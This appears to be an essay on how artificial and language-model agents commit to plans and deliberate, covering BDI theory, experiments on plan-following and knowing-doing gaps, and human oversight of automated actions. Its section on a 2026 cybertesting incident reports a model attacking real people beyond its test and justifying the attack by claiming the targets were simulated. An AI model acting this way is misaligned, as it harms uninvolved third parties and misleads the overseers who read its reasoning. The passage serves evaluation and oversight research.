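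In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this account into a design for artificial agents. A compatibility filter checks whether each new option fits the agent's existing plans. If it fits, the agent deliberates about it. If it clashes, the filter blocks it unless the option also triggers a "filter override", a set of conditions under which the agent will reconsider a plan. This filter enforces the agent's own earlier choices, unlike the shop's rule against interruptions, which filtered out the restart in the disk example.

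The paper's example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a faulty video display, assumes the picture tube has burnt out, and brings a new one. On arrival, it finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind. Using the spare would conflict with its plan to install the tube it brought, and nothing about the spare triggers the override, so Rosie installs its own tube without comparing the two.

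Suppose Rosie instead finds that somebody has turned off the display's contrast. Turning it back up also clashes with the plan to replace the tube, but it is so much cheaper that it triggers the override. Rosie deliberates, drops its plan and adjusts the contrast. The override only makes Rosie consider the option, so it could still have kept its plan after deliberating.

An agent can be right to block an option even if the option is better. The spare tube might be slightly better, but comparing the tubes could take time that Rosie needs for its next repair. The override can also waste time. If Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable, the override may trigger a complicated comparison of repair and replacement for a tiny gain.

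Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it doesn't. They argue that no filter can always select the right options for deliberation. If a filter let through only the options worth adopting, the agent could adopt them without deliberating. A real filter is cruder, and adjusting it to prevent wasted deliberation makes the agent miss more opportunities.

### The control loop

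Bratman's ideas led to a family of designs called belief-desire-intention agents, or BDI agents, which represent separately what the agent believes, what it wants and what it has decided to do. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, give a control loop for such agents that comes to this:

1. Set the beliefs B and the intentions I to their starting values, with an empty plan.
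2. Take in the next observation.
3. Update B to fit the observation.
4. Run the test reconsider(B, I). If the answer is no, skip to line 8.
5. Generate the options available, given B and I.
6. Choose among them, which gives a new I.
7. If the current plan no longer suits B and I, make a new plan.
8. If the plan has any actions left, execute the first and remove it from the plan.
9. Go back to line 2.

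In the disk example, the agent records the alarm about slow pages at line 3, the test at line 4 returns no, and the agent carries on with its plan at line 8. When the agent observes the faulty program filling the disk with new logs, the test returns yes, and the agent may choose to stop that program first.

The agent deliberates before every action if the test always returns yes, and finishes its plan whatever happens if the test always returns no. Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents*, describe this as a dilemma, because constant reconsideration may take too much computation and unconditional commitment may leave the agent with a plan that no longer works. The test must also take much less computation than lines 5 to 7, or the agent might as well deliberate every time.

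### Three kinds of commitment

An agent can base the test on the state of its current intention. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three strategies for an agent that intends to bring about some result φ:

| Commitment | The agent drops the intention when |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes φ |
| Single-minded | it believes φ, or it no longer believes that φ is possible |
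| Open-minded | it believes φ, or it no longer has φ as a goal |

Suppose the on-call agent intends to enlarge the disk, but the storage provider says it has no space left. A blindly committed agent keeps asking for space, while a single-minded agent gives up. If the provider has plenty of space but the owner closes the shop permanently, the single-minded agent still enlarges the disk. The open-minded agent stops in both cases, because in this logic an agent can have a goal only if it believes the goal is achievable. An agent can also mix strategies, such as being open-minded about ends and single-minded about means.

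Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. This follows because one of their axioms is that no intention lasts forever, and a blindly committed agent can drop an intention only by coming to believe that it has achieved it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has actually succeeded unless its beliefs are also true. Rao and Georgeff concede that their first theorems are less useful than one would like, partly because they hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

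An air-traffic system called OASIS, tested at Sydney airport in the 1990s, used single-minded commitment. One of its agents worked out the order of landings. According to Rao and Georgeff, this agent kept to its schedule until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. OASIS ignored any change in the wind that still let the aircraft meet their times, whereas under classical decision theory the agent would recalculate the whole schedule whenever the wind changed.

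### How often to reconsider

Researchers have tested commitment in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear while an agent tries to fill them for points. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare agents that reconsidered on a fixed schedule. The cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, the bold agent only after finishing its current plan, and others after a set number of ticks. According to Cariani's summary in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time deliberating, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

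In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the work in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to manage fuel and earned more points for filling a hole with tiles of a matching shape. The experiment tested each combination of 14 commitment levels and 11 rates of change in 51 runs of 80,000 ticks. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest- and fastest-changing worlds.

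The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, reached a peak and then shrank. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so it gains little by ignoring them. In a faster world, deliberation uses up time that the agent needs for acting. In a very fast world, the agent completes so few tasks that missing a good one lowers its score more, and both agents score badly anyway.

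The two studies had different results in fast-changing worlds, where Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents outperformed bold ones but Pollack's never did. One likely reason is that Pollack's filter had an override, so even a strongly committed agent could respond to an important new option, while Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent had to finish its plan first. If so, a strongly committed agent can do well in a fast-changing world as long as it has a good override.

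### The value of further computation

A fixed schedule takes no account of what has changed. Schut and Wooldridge instead have the agent estimate whether deliberation is worthwhile, using a method from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats a computation as an action with a value of its own. In simplified notation, the value of a computation d is:

V(d) = E[U(action chosen after d)] − U(action the agent would take now) − C(d)

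Here U is the estimated value of an action, E is the average over what the computation might reveal, and C(d) is the value lost to the time the computation takes. The agent carries out the most valuable computation available. When no computation has a positive value, it stops and acts.

In the disk example, the expected value is 80 for deleting the logs and 72 for enlarging the disk. Suppose the agent could search the payment records and learn for certain whether the logs are safe to delete. There is a 95 percent chance that they are, and the agent would then delete them for a value of 100. Otherwise it would enlarge the disk for a value of 72. The average is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 72 = 98.6, which is 18.6 more than the expected value of deleting the logs now.

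If the agent loses 2 points for each minute of delay, a five-minute search is worth 18.6 − 10 = 8.6 points, so the agent should search. A ten-minute search is worth 18.6 − 20 = −1.4 points, so the agent should delete the logs at once, even though doing so might destroy a needed record. A computation that can't change the choice, such as working out exactly how long the deletion will take, is never worth a delay.

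Estimating the value of further computation also takes time. Russell and Wefald therefore consider one computation at a time and assume that the agent will act straight after it. This can make the agent stop too early, because two searches that would change its choice only if it did both each look worthless. In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge found that an agent using their version of the method did better than agents with fixed policies. But they assumed that the agent knew the statistics of how its world changed, which an on-call agent may not know.

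Cariani doubts that an agent can estimate the value of deliberating both accurately and with little computation. A related Tileworld model compares the agent's distance from its chosen hole with a figure based on the number of new holes. Cariani regards this as a rough test of the agent's surroundings that hardly measures the value of deliberating. But accurately comparing two options would take nearly as much computation as deliberation itself.

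Cariani proposes looking only at factors that the agent already knows or can check almost for free, such as a hole's points or its distance. An option that clashes with the current plan triggers reconsideration if, for at least one such factor i:

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current option) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ is how good the option is on that factor, and τᵢ is a threshold for it. Suppose the threshold for points is 3. An agent heading for a 4-point hole ignores a new 6-point hole but reconsiders when a 9-point hole appears. It checks whether the 9-point hole is too far away only once it deliberates.

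Cariani's test takes little computation, but it can miss an option that is moderately better on every factor and far better overall. Designers can add factors, such as how much closer an option brings the agent to a target score, though each addition makes the test more like full deliberation. The agent also needs a rule like single-minded commitment to detect when its current plan has become impossible. Nobody has yet compared the proposal with its rivals in simulations, and Cariani considers that comparison urgent.

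### Why no deadline is certain

An engineer might give an agent a deadline and a default action to take if it hasn't decided by then. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that even this can't guarantee a decision in time, because no device can be certain to make a discrete choice within a fixed time if its input can vary continuously.

The name comes from a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay. The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and A(x) is the donkey's position after some fixed time if it starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in the later position, A(x) can't jump from 0 to 1, so some starting points must leave the donkey between the bales. This is true for any fixed time, so from some starting points the donkey is still between the bales when it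 starves.

The argument still applies when the agent has a default. Suppose a driver at a railway crossing follows the rule "wait if you can't decide whether it's safe to cross". The driver must still decide whether they can decide, and may start across, hesitate and stop on the track. Random disturbances don't help, since they are as likely to push someone into indecision as out of it. The argument depends on continuity, which Lamport believes also holds in quantum physics but can't prove in general.

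Computers mostly avoid the problem because they store numbers as clearly separate voltages, so an agent can compare scores of 80.1 and 80.0 in a fixed number of steps. The problem occurs when a signal comes from outside at an arbitrary moment, such as an engineer's approval that reaches the server just as the timer runs out. If 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes", a circuit may briefly hold 2.5 volts, which one part of the computer may read as "yes" and another as "no".

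Hardware designers allow a circuit a little extra time to decide, because the chance that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If it falls tenfold every nanosecond, ten extra nanoseconds make it ten billion times smaller. A deadline for deciding should therefore come somewhat before the action must begin. A language-model agent is far more likely to miss a deadline because of slow reasoning than because of an undecided circuit, and a margin helps with that too.

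A default works best if it is already in force and safe to continue. Lamport describes a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road who can't decide which side to pass. If the driver slows down early enough to stop before the tree, they won't hit it even if they take a long time to choose a side. The on-call agent could similarly pause the program that is filling the disk before it compares repairs. An aeroplane has no such default because it can't stop in the air.

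### Trying options and acting once

How long an agent should deliberate also depends on whether it can try its options without consequences. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. "Selection" is a whole search, in which a system can try an option, see how good it is and try another, and only the final output matters. In "control", the system takes a single path through the world, and each step can change which later steps are possible. An algorithm that tests thousands of designs in a simulation is selecting, while a heat-seeking missile is controlling. A chess program does both, since it searches many moves but plays only one each turn.

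The on-call agent can try every repair, including deletion, on a copy of the server and reset the copy after each one. On the real server, it can't compress the logs once it has deleted them. If it has no copy, it can still search by predicting what each repair would do, but those predictions are only as accurate as its model of the server.

Demski acknowledges that the distinction is not sharp. Search also involves control, because an agent can't get back the time it spends evaluating a candidate. Russell and Wefald's method controls a search.

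### Language-model agents that think too long

*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) defines overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. An agent fixing a program can predict a test's result or run the test. Predicting saves time and uses less of the model's limited context, but the errors build up, and even unlimited thinking time wouldn't remove them.

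*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) found that reasoning models often wrote out several future actions and the observations they expected from them. In the BDI loop, this is like skipping line 2 and updating the agent's beliefs from its own guesses. The study also measured how often DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 overthought on nine tasks. DeepSeek-R1 overthought most often in web shopping, but the study counted its long reasoning about which tool to use as genuine deep thinking, so length alone is a poor sign of overthinking. Both models date from early 2025, so their rates may not apply to current agents.

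### Language-model agents that drop their plans

Agents can also stop too soon. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which presents a framework for evaluating agents, describes a search agent that gave its final answer without completing the investigation in its latest plan.

This seems to be common. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then carry them out one action at a time, with nothing to enforce the plans. A program checked whether each agent had completed the steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. On three benchmarks, covering web tasks, software repairs and simulated household chores, the agents followed 12 to 45 percent of their plans. On a fourth, also of web tasks, they followed 42 to 68 percent.

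Agents kept to longer plans much less often. On one web benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73 percent of its shortest plans but only 6 percent of those with more than ten steps. Some of that drop is expected, since an agent that completes each step 90 percent of the time would complete a three-step plan 73 percent of the time and an eleven-step plan only 31 percent. The check also didn't account for why an agent left its plan, so it counted a sensible change of mind as a failure.

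Oota and colleagues then used software that enforced a chosen style of planning. The success rate rose from 48 to 92 percent on the household chores and from 36 to 44 percent on the software repairs. Commitment may not explain all of the larger gain. The best style for the chores was to carry out several plans separately and have a judge pick the best result, which is selection in Demski's sense. This requires starting again after each attempt, which an agent in a real kitchen couldn't do. The models were also poor at choosing a style for themselves. They would have done better by always using the single best style for each model and benchmark.

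*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that keeping to a plan matters, because the researchers changed only the agent's plan. They examined 21,120 attempts by four models to fix software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. Compliance was the geometric mean of three fractions, which measured whether the agent carried out the planned phases, followed their order and avoided adding others. An agent that only found and patched the code would score 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for a compliance of about 0.63.

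The agents fixed fewer bugs without a plan. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and raised the success rate, which suggests that some agents had lost track of the plan rather than rejected it. But agents did worse with a poor plan than with none, and adding early phases that looked sensible could also make results worse. Some departures from the plan may have been reasonable. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and Liu and colleagues think it may have been adapting its approach to the difficulty of the problem. The compliance score does not distinguish this from forgetting the plan.

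## Do language-model agents do what their own reasoning recommends?

A knowing-doing gap occurs when a model's own correct reasoning recommends one action and the model takes another, although nothing has changed in between. This is harder to justify than dropping a plan because, for example, a bug turned out to be easier to fix than it looked. The knowing-doing gap also differs from the selection gap over sampled candidates, because the model writes only one piece of reasoning and takes one action.

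Like weakness of will in people, a gap between a language-model agent's judgment and its actions is hard to prove, because an observer has to know what the agent judged when it acted. Researchers can read the model's written reasoning, ask it separate questions about the situation, or measure its internal activity. These methods can give different results, so a study's conclusion can depend on which result it treats as what the model knew.

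### Computing the right button and pressing another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a gambling task called the multi-armed bandit. The model chooses among several buttons, each of which gives a random reward that varies around a fixed average, and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. It must use some presses to find out which buttons give high rewards, which leaves fewer for the best one.

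To separate knowing what to do from doing it, the researchers told the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out the upper-confidence-bound rule, calculate every button's score and press the button with the highest score. The rule favours buttons the model has seldom tried and puts untried buttons first. In one of the paper's example prompts, the rewards so far are 0.5 for red, 0.1 for blue, −0.5 for orange, and 0.3 and 0.24 for green. The model has not yet pressed yellow, so yellow has priority under the rule. A greedy model presses red, which has the highest average reward among the buttons already tried.

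The model's written calculation identified the right button 87 percent of the time. When it did, the model still pressed the greedy button far more often than the recommended one, by 58 percent to 21. (The paper's introduction gives 64 percent for greedy presses.)

These figures are less general than they look, because a greedy press counts as a failure only while some buttons remain untried. After that, the greedy button and the recommended one are the same. With ten buttons, the 27B model typically tried only 65 percent of them in 50 presses. When the researchers had it try every button first, it did almost as well as the rule. The model could use the results from buttons it had tried, but it tended to stay with one that had given a reward instead of trying a new one.

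Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote its reasoning and then pressed a button. Training made the kinds of text that led to higher rewards more likely, with a penalty for answers that named no valid button. After 30,000 updates, both models collected more reward, and the share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. Adding an extra point for pressing an untried button further raised the share of buttons tried, from 50 to 70 percent. A model trained to answer without written reasoning barely matched an untrained model that reasoned, so the reasoning did influence the presses.

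The paper credits this training with narrowing the knowing-doing gap, but the researchers measured the gap in the 27B model and trained the two smaller ones. Their evidence that training increased exploration is therefore stronger than their evidence that it narrowed the gap. The study dates from April 2025 and used models from 2024, so its percentages may not apply to current agents. Later studies found similar gaps in newer models, although these models were also fairly small and the tasks were different.

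### Needing a tool and not calling it

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models call a tool when they need one. A question that is easy for one model may be too hard for another, so they had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. They then offered each model a calculator for arithmetic or a search tool for factual questions.

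The four models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, were wrong about whether to call the tool on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator needlessly on 38 percent of the arithmetic problems and failed to call it when it needed to on under 4 percent, whereas Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it when it needed to on 39 percent.

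Cheng and colleagues used probes to test whether the models recognised when they needed a tool. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads and writes. One probe predicted whether a tool was necessary, and another predicted whether the model would call it. In the two 8B models, most wrong decisions occurred where the first probe was right but the model acted otherwise, often even when the probe was confident. Just before the model began its answer, the two probes relied on nearly unrelated patterns, which may explain why the signal that a tool was needed had so little effect on whether the model called it.

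The researchers then used the first probe to control tool calls, forcing one when the probe predicted that the model needed the tool and blocking one otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, wrong decisions fell from 42 to 9 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 38 to 15 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On factual questions, they fell from 30 to 20 percent for Qwen and from 29 to 16 percent for Llama.

The activations clearly contain useful information, but the models may never have used it to form a judgment, so they may not have ignored one. A probe could predict that a sum is hard from its length. The researchers also trained the probe on their own definition of need, under which using a calculator is an error if the model would get the sum right without it. A model that checks such a sum may just be following a more cautious choice rule.

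### Measuring the gap in a maze

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate bad information from bad selection. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, make 3,194 decisions over 200 attempts at a text maze. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, it was shown the whole maze but none of its earlier moves, wrote out its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down.

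The method needs estimates of what the model believes and what it values. Probes estimate its beliefs as a probability for each possible state, which consists of the agent's location, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates its values by finding those that best explain the model's actual moves, assuming that it follows a softmax rule and so usually moves to states it values more.

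Let v(s, a) be the value of the state that move a leads to from state s, and let m be the move that the model made. E averages over the possible states, weighted by their estimated probabilities, and each maximum is over the four moves. Then:

expected regret = E[max v(s, a)] − E[v(s, m)]

belief-action gap = max E[v(s, a)] − E[v(s, m)]

value of perfect information = E[max v(s, a)] − max E[v(s, a)]

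Expected regret is the sum of the belief-action gap and the value of perfect information. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in either of two cells. Going left is worth 10 from the first cell and 0 from the second, going right is worth 0 and 10, going up is worth 6 from both, and going down is worth 0 from both. Up is the best move, with an average of 6 against 5 for left or right. If the model goes left, its belief-action gap is 6 − 5 = 1. An agent that knew its cell could always get 10, so perfect information is worth 10 − 6 = 4. The expected regret is therefore 5, of which 4 comes from not knowing the cell and 1 from not choosing the best move given what the agent knows.

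The researchers compared moves that the model made after reasoning with moves that they forced it to make at once:

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the gap was 43 percent smaller, although the probes were less certain about the agent's state. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the moves closer to what the estimated beliefs and values recommended, without giving the model a clearer picture of the maze. In three cases, the model tried to walk into a wall but correctly answered a separate question about whether the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, and the question may have brought out information that the model didn't use when it moved.

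The estimates behind the main result are weak. In states not used for training, the probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after, compared with 2.6 percent for guessing among the 39 open cells. The estimated values predicted 29.2 percent of the model's moves without reasoning and 45.2 percent after reasoning, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

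The improvement in predicting moves is a problem because the researchers fitted the values to the model's own moves, separately for each condition. If the values describe the moves better after reasoning, the gap will tend to shrink even if the model doesn't choose more consistently. The gap also fell from 0.316 to 0.199 in states that were new to the probes, but this doesn't rule out that explanation.

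### When the move settles

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the choice developed in 1,276 decisions. They cut off the reasoning at up to 80 points, required an answer at each one, and recorded the probability of each move. They defined the commitment point as the earliest point after which the most probable move never changed.

Before any reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.34, a little above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The most probable move changed an average of six times before it settled, at a median of 49 percent of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly announced the move, the preference almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. The median length of the reasoning was 1,480 tokens, so a reader would often learn of the choice long after it had settled.

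"Commitment" means less here than it does for Bratman. Researchers can identify the point of commitment only in retrospect. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move later changed in about 9 percent of cases. Commitment's lead over the announcement in the text also depends on a strict definition, which excludes any announcement after which the model mentions another move.

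Written reasoning can still matter when the commitment point comes early. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another, the model mostly followed the reasoning. On average, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from that prompt. An engineer could adapt this method to test selection separately from evaluation.

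Adding one sentence could change the model's choice. When the researchers wrote that the second most probable move was correct, the model switched to it every time if its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move less than 10 percent of the time. Pushing the model's activations towards a particular move succeeded in only 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than a random push. The text therefore considerably affects this model's moves, although a sentence that states the answer is more like an order than a reason.

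### Does the decision come before the reasoning?

If a model decides before it reasons, its reasoning may match its action only because the model wrote it to fit. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such early decisions in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, when they chose whether to call a tool. Just before the models began to reason, a probe could predict the decision with a score above 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These early predictions agreed with predictions from the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time.

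To test whether this early signal affects the decision, the researchers took the average difference in activations between cases with and without a tool call and added it to the model's activations or subtracted it, a method called activation steering. Steering flipped 7 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while using a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

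In one example, a user asked for a song when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the tool didn't fit the request, but then concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100. When steering made a model call a tool, its reasoning often included invented facts or user wishes to justify the call.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a decision that seems to form during the reasoning. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. A probe applied before the reasoning scored 0.664 on the same scale, hardly better than the 0.631 for a classifier that saw only the text of the conversation. Applied after the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976, though it may have been detecting the conclusion that the model had just written.

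Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered, and found that it affected decisions only modestly. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but neutral filler of the same length changed even more, because the model almost always speaks when something disrupts its usual reasoning. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the originals than filler did.

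Both studies may be right about their own tasks. The prompt often settles whether to call a tool, for example when a user asks for music and no tool can play it, but a group conversation seldom contains such a clear cue that it is time to speak. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that changing one verb in a coding request, such as "write" to "discuss", could switch Qwen3-8B from calling a tool to answering in text. The model was not using written reasoning, so it had to decide by the end of the prompt. Adding or removing a single pattern of activations at that point reversed the decision in every test pair, although the researchers had selected pairs in which the verb made a difference. The formatting instructions for tool calls made the model strongly inclined to call one, and verbs such as "discuss" suppressed this tendency.

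The same network can form its decision early or late, depending on its training and on whether it reasons first. After Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B to give its decision without reasoning, a probe for that decision scored 0.997 before the model had written anything.

Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes may have picked up features of the prompt that would predict a tool call even if the model had not yet decided. They also kept steering the model while it reasoned, which may have changed its decision. A better test would steer a model only before it begins to reason, on both kinds of task, and compare every probe with a classifier given only the text.

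Okcu and colleagues' maze results suggest that a model can start with a weak preference and revise it several times as it reasons. An early signal might predict many decisions correctly before the model has settled any of them. How often reasoning overturns the first preference probably depends on how much of the answer is obvious from the prompt.

### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

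A gap between judgment and action matters more when the action could hurt someone. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran such tests with access to the open internet and with some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

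Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but similar results appeared in models from other providers.

The model's judgment may have been different when it acted, in which case this apparent akrasia was not akrasia. In the replays, it often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. If it acted on that belief, its action matched its reasoning, but the reasoning was faulty. The model would then resemble Holton's drinker, whose judgment has changed by the time he pours the third glass.

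However, the model gave a different answer when the researchers asked it directly. Its claim that the targets were simulated may therefore have been a justification for an attack it was already inclined to make, much as the steered Qwen model justified setting the volume. The direct question may also have made the model consider the people involved more carefully than it did during the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. Someone who reads only the reasoning may conclude that the model thinks it is attacking a simulation and would behave well in the real world. They advise evaluators to treat an attack as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the target as simulated. AISI has also strengthened the security and monitoring of its tests, on the principle that a test environment must prevent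 harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

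## When should a system choose alone, and when should it only propose?

One way to keep a bad choice from doing harm is to have the agent generate and evaluate the options and let a person select one. Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms had to decide at which step a machine should stop long before language models existed.

### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing that action. In a hospital, a machine could notice an abnormal heartbeat, diagnose the cause, choose a treatment and run the pump that delivers the drug. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a machine could make the whole diagnosis and leave the choice of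 treatment to a doctor.

For the selection stage, the model uses a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. Applied to the on-call agent with the full disk, it runs roughly like this:

| Level | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves everything to the engineer |
| 2–4 | Offers all the repairs it can find, a few of them, or only one |
| 5 | Carries out its chosen repair if the engineer approves |
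| 6 | Carries out its chosen repair unless the engineer vetoes it in time |
| 7–9 | Acts first, then tells the engineer always, on request, or when it sees fit |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the engineer |

The engineer selects among options only at the lowest levels. An engineer who can only accept or refuse a single repair is acting as a filter, because the agent has already picked the candidate. If the engineer is asleep, the agent does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, even though the two levels look similar.

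### What people lose when the machine chooses

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation. They measured the relationship between automation and performance with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if performance always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent trend. When the automation worked, the average tau was 0.51, so more automation generally meant better performance. When it failed and people had to take over, the average was −0.34. The team calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

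Harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing the situation to selecting the action. In the experiments that included this change, tau was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who still choose the actions have to keep track of the situation, which prepares them to take over. They recommend leaving people some part in selection wherever a takeover matters.

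The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it seems to be the average of only two experiments, with taus of −0.82 and −1, by overlapping teams. Tau also measures only the direction of a change, so a small loss of performance counts as much as a disastrous one.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the results apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. The taus for routine performance in those four were −0.82, 0, 0 and 1, which show no pattern. Only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

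In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported a test with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. More automation did not make the operators worse at handling faults. But Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the fault was in one of the plant's valves, while the automation that guided operators through their procedures kept working. Working automation may well help people deal with a broken valve. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues accept that how far the effect holds in real workplaces is still an open question, so the 2014 result is better used as a warning than as a prediction.

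### People who approve agents' actions

Many coding agents work at level 5 and ask before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, but users also seem to look harder at plans than at single commands, since they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them.

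Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6 percent of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught just six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6 percent.

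Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing human approval with the classifier in its own product. The testers were not risking their own code. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Still, the figures would need a very large correction for the testers to look like good reviewers.

People outside the software industry did better in a different task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action approved 40 percent of the seven. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since 88 percent of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The approval rate for the other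 six actions was 32 percent.

Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions it proposed. Their rules had mostly postponed the decision, and they were more permissive when they had to make it. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

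Reviewers can also look carefully and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which passed the visible checks. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such faults. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79 percent of the faults they missed. A failed check made them more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a failed check, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

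A clearer account of an agent's work may not help people judge its answers more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 12 participants, who found errors sooner but were not meaningfully more accurate, and felt more confident in the answers whose errors they missed. In the team's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often pointed out that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

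### When asking is worth its cost

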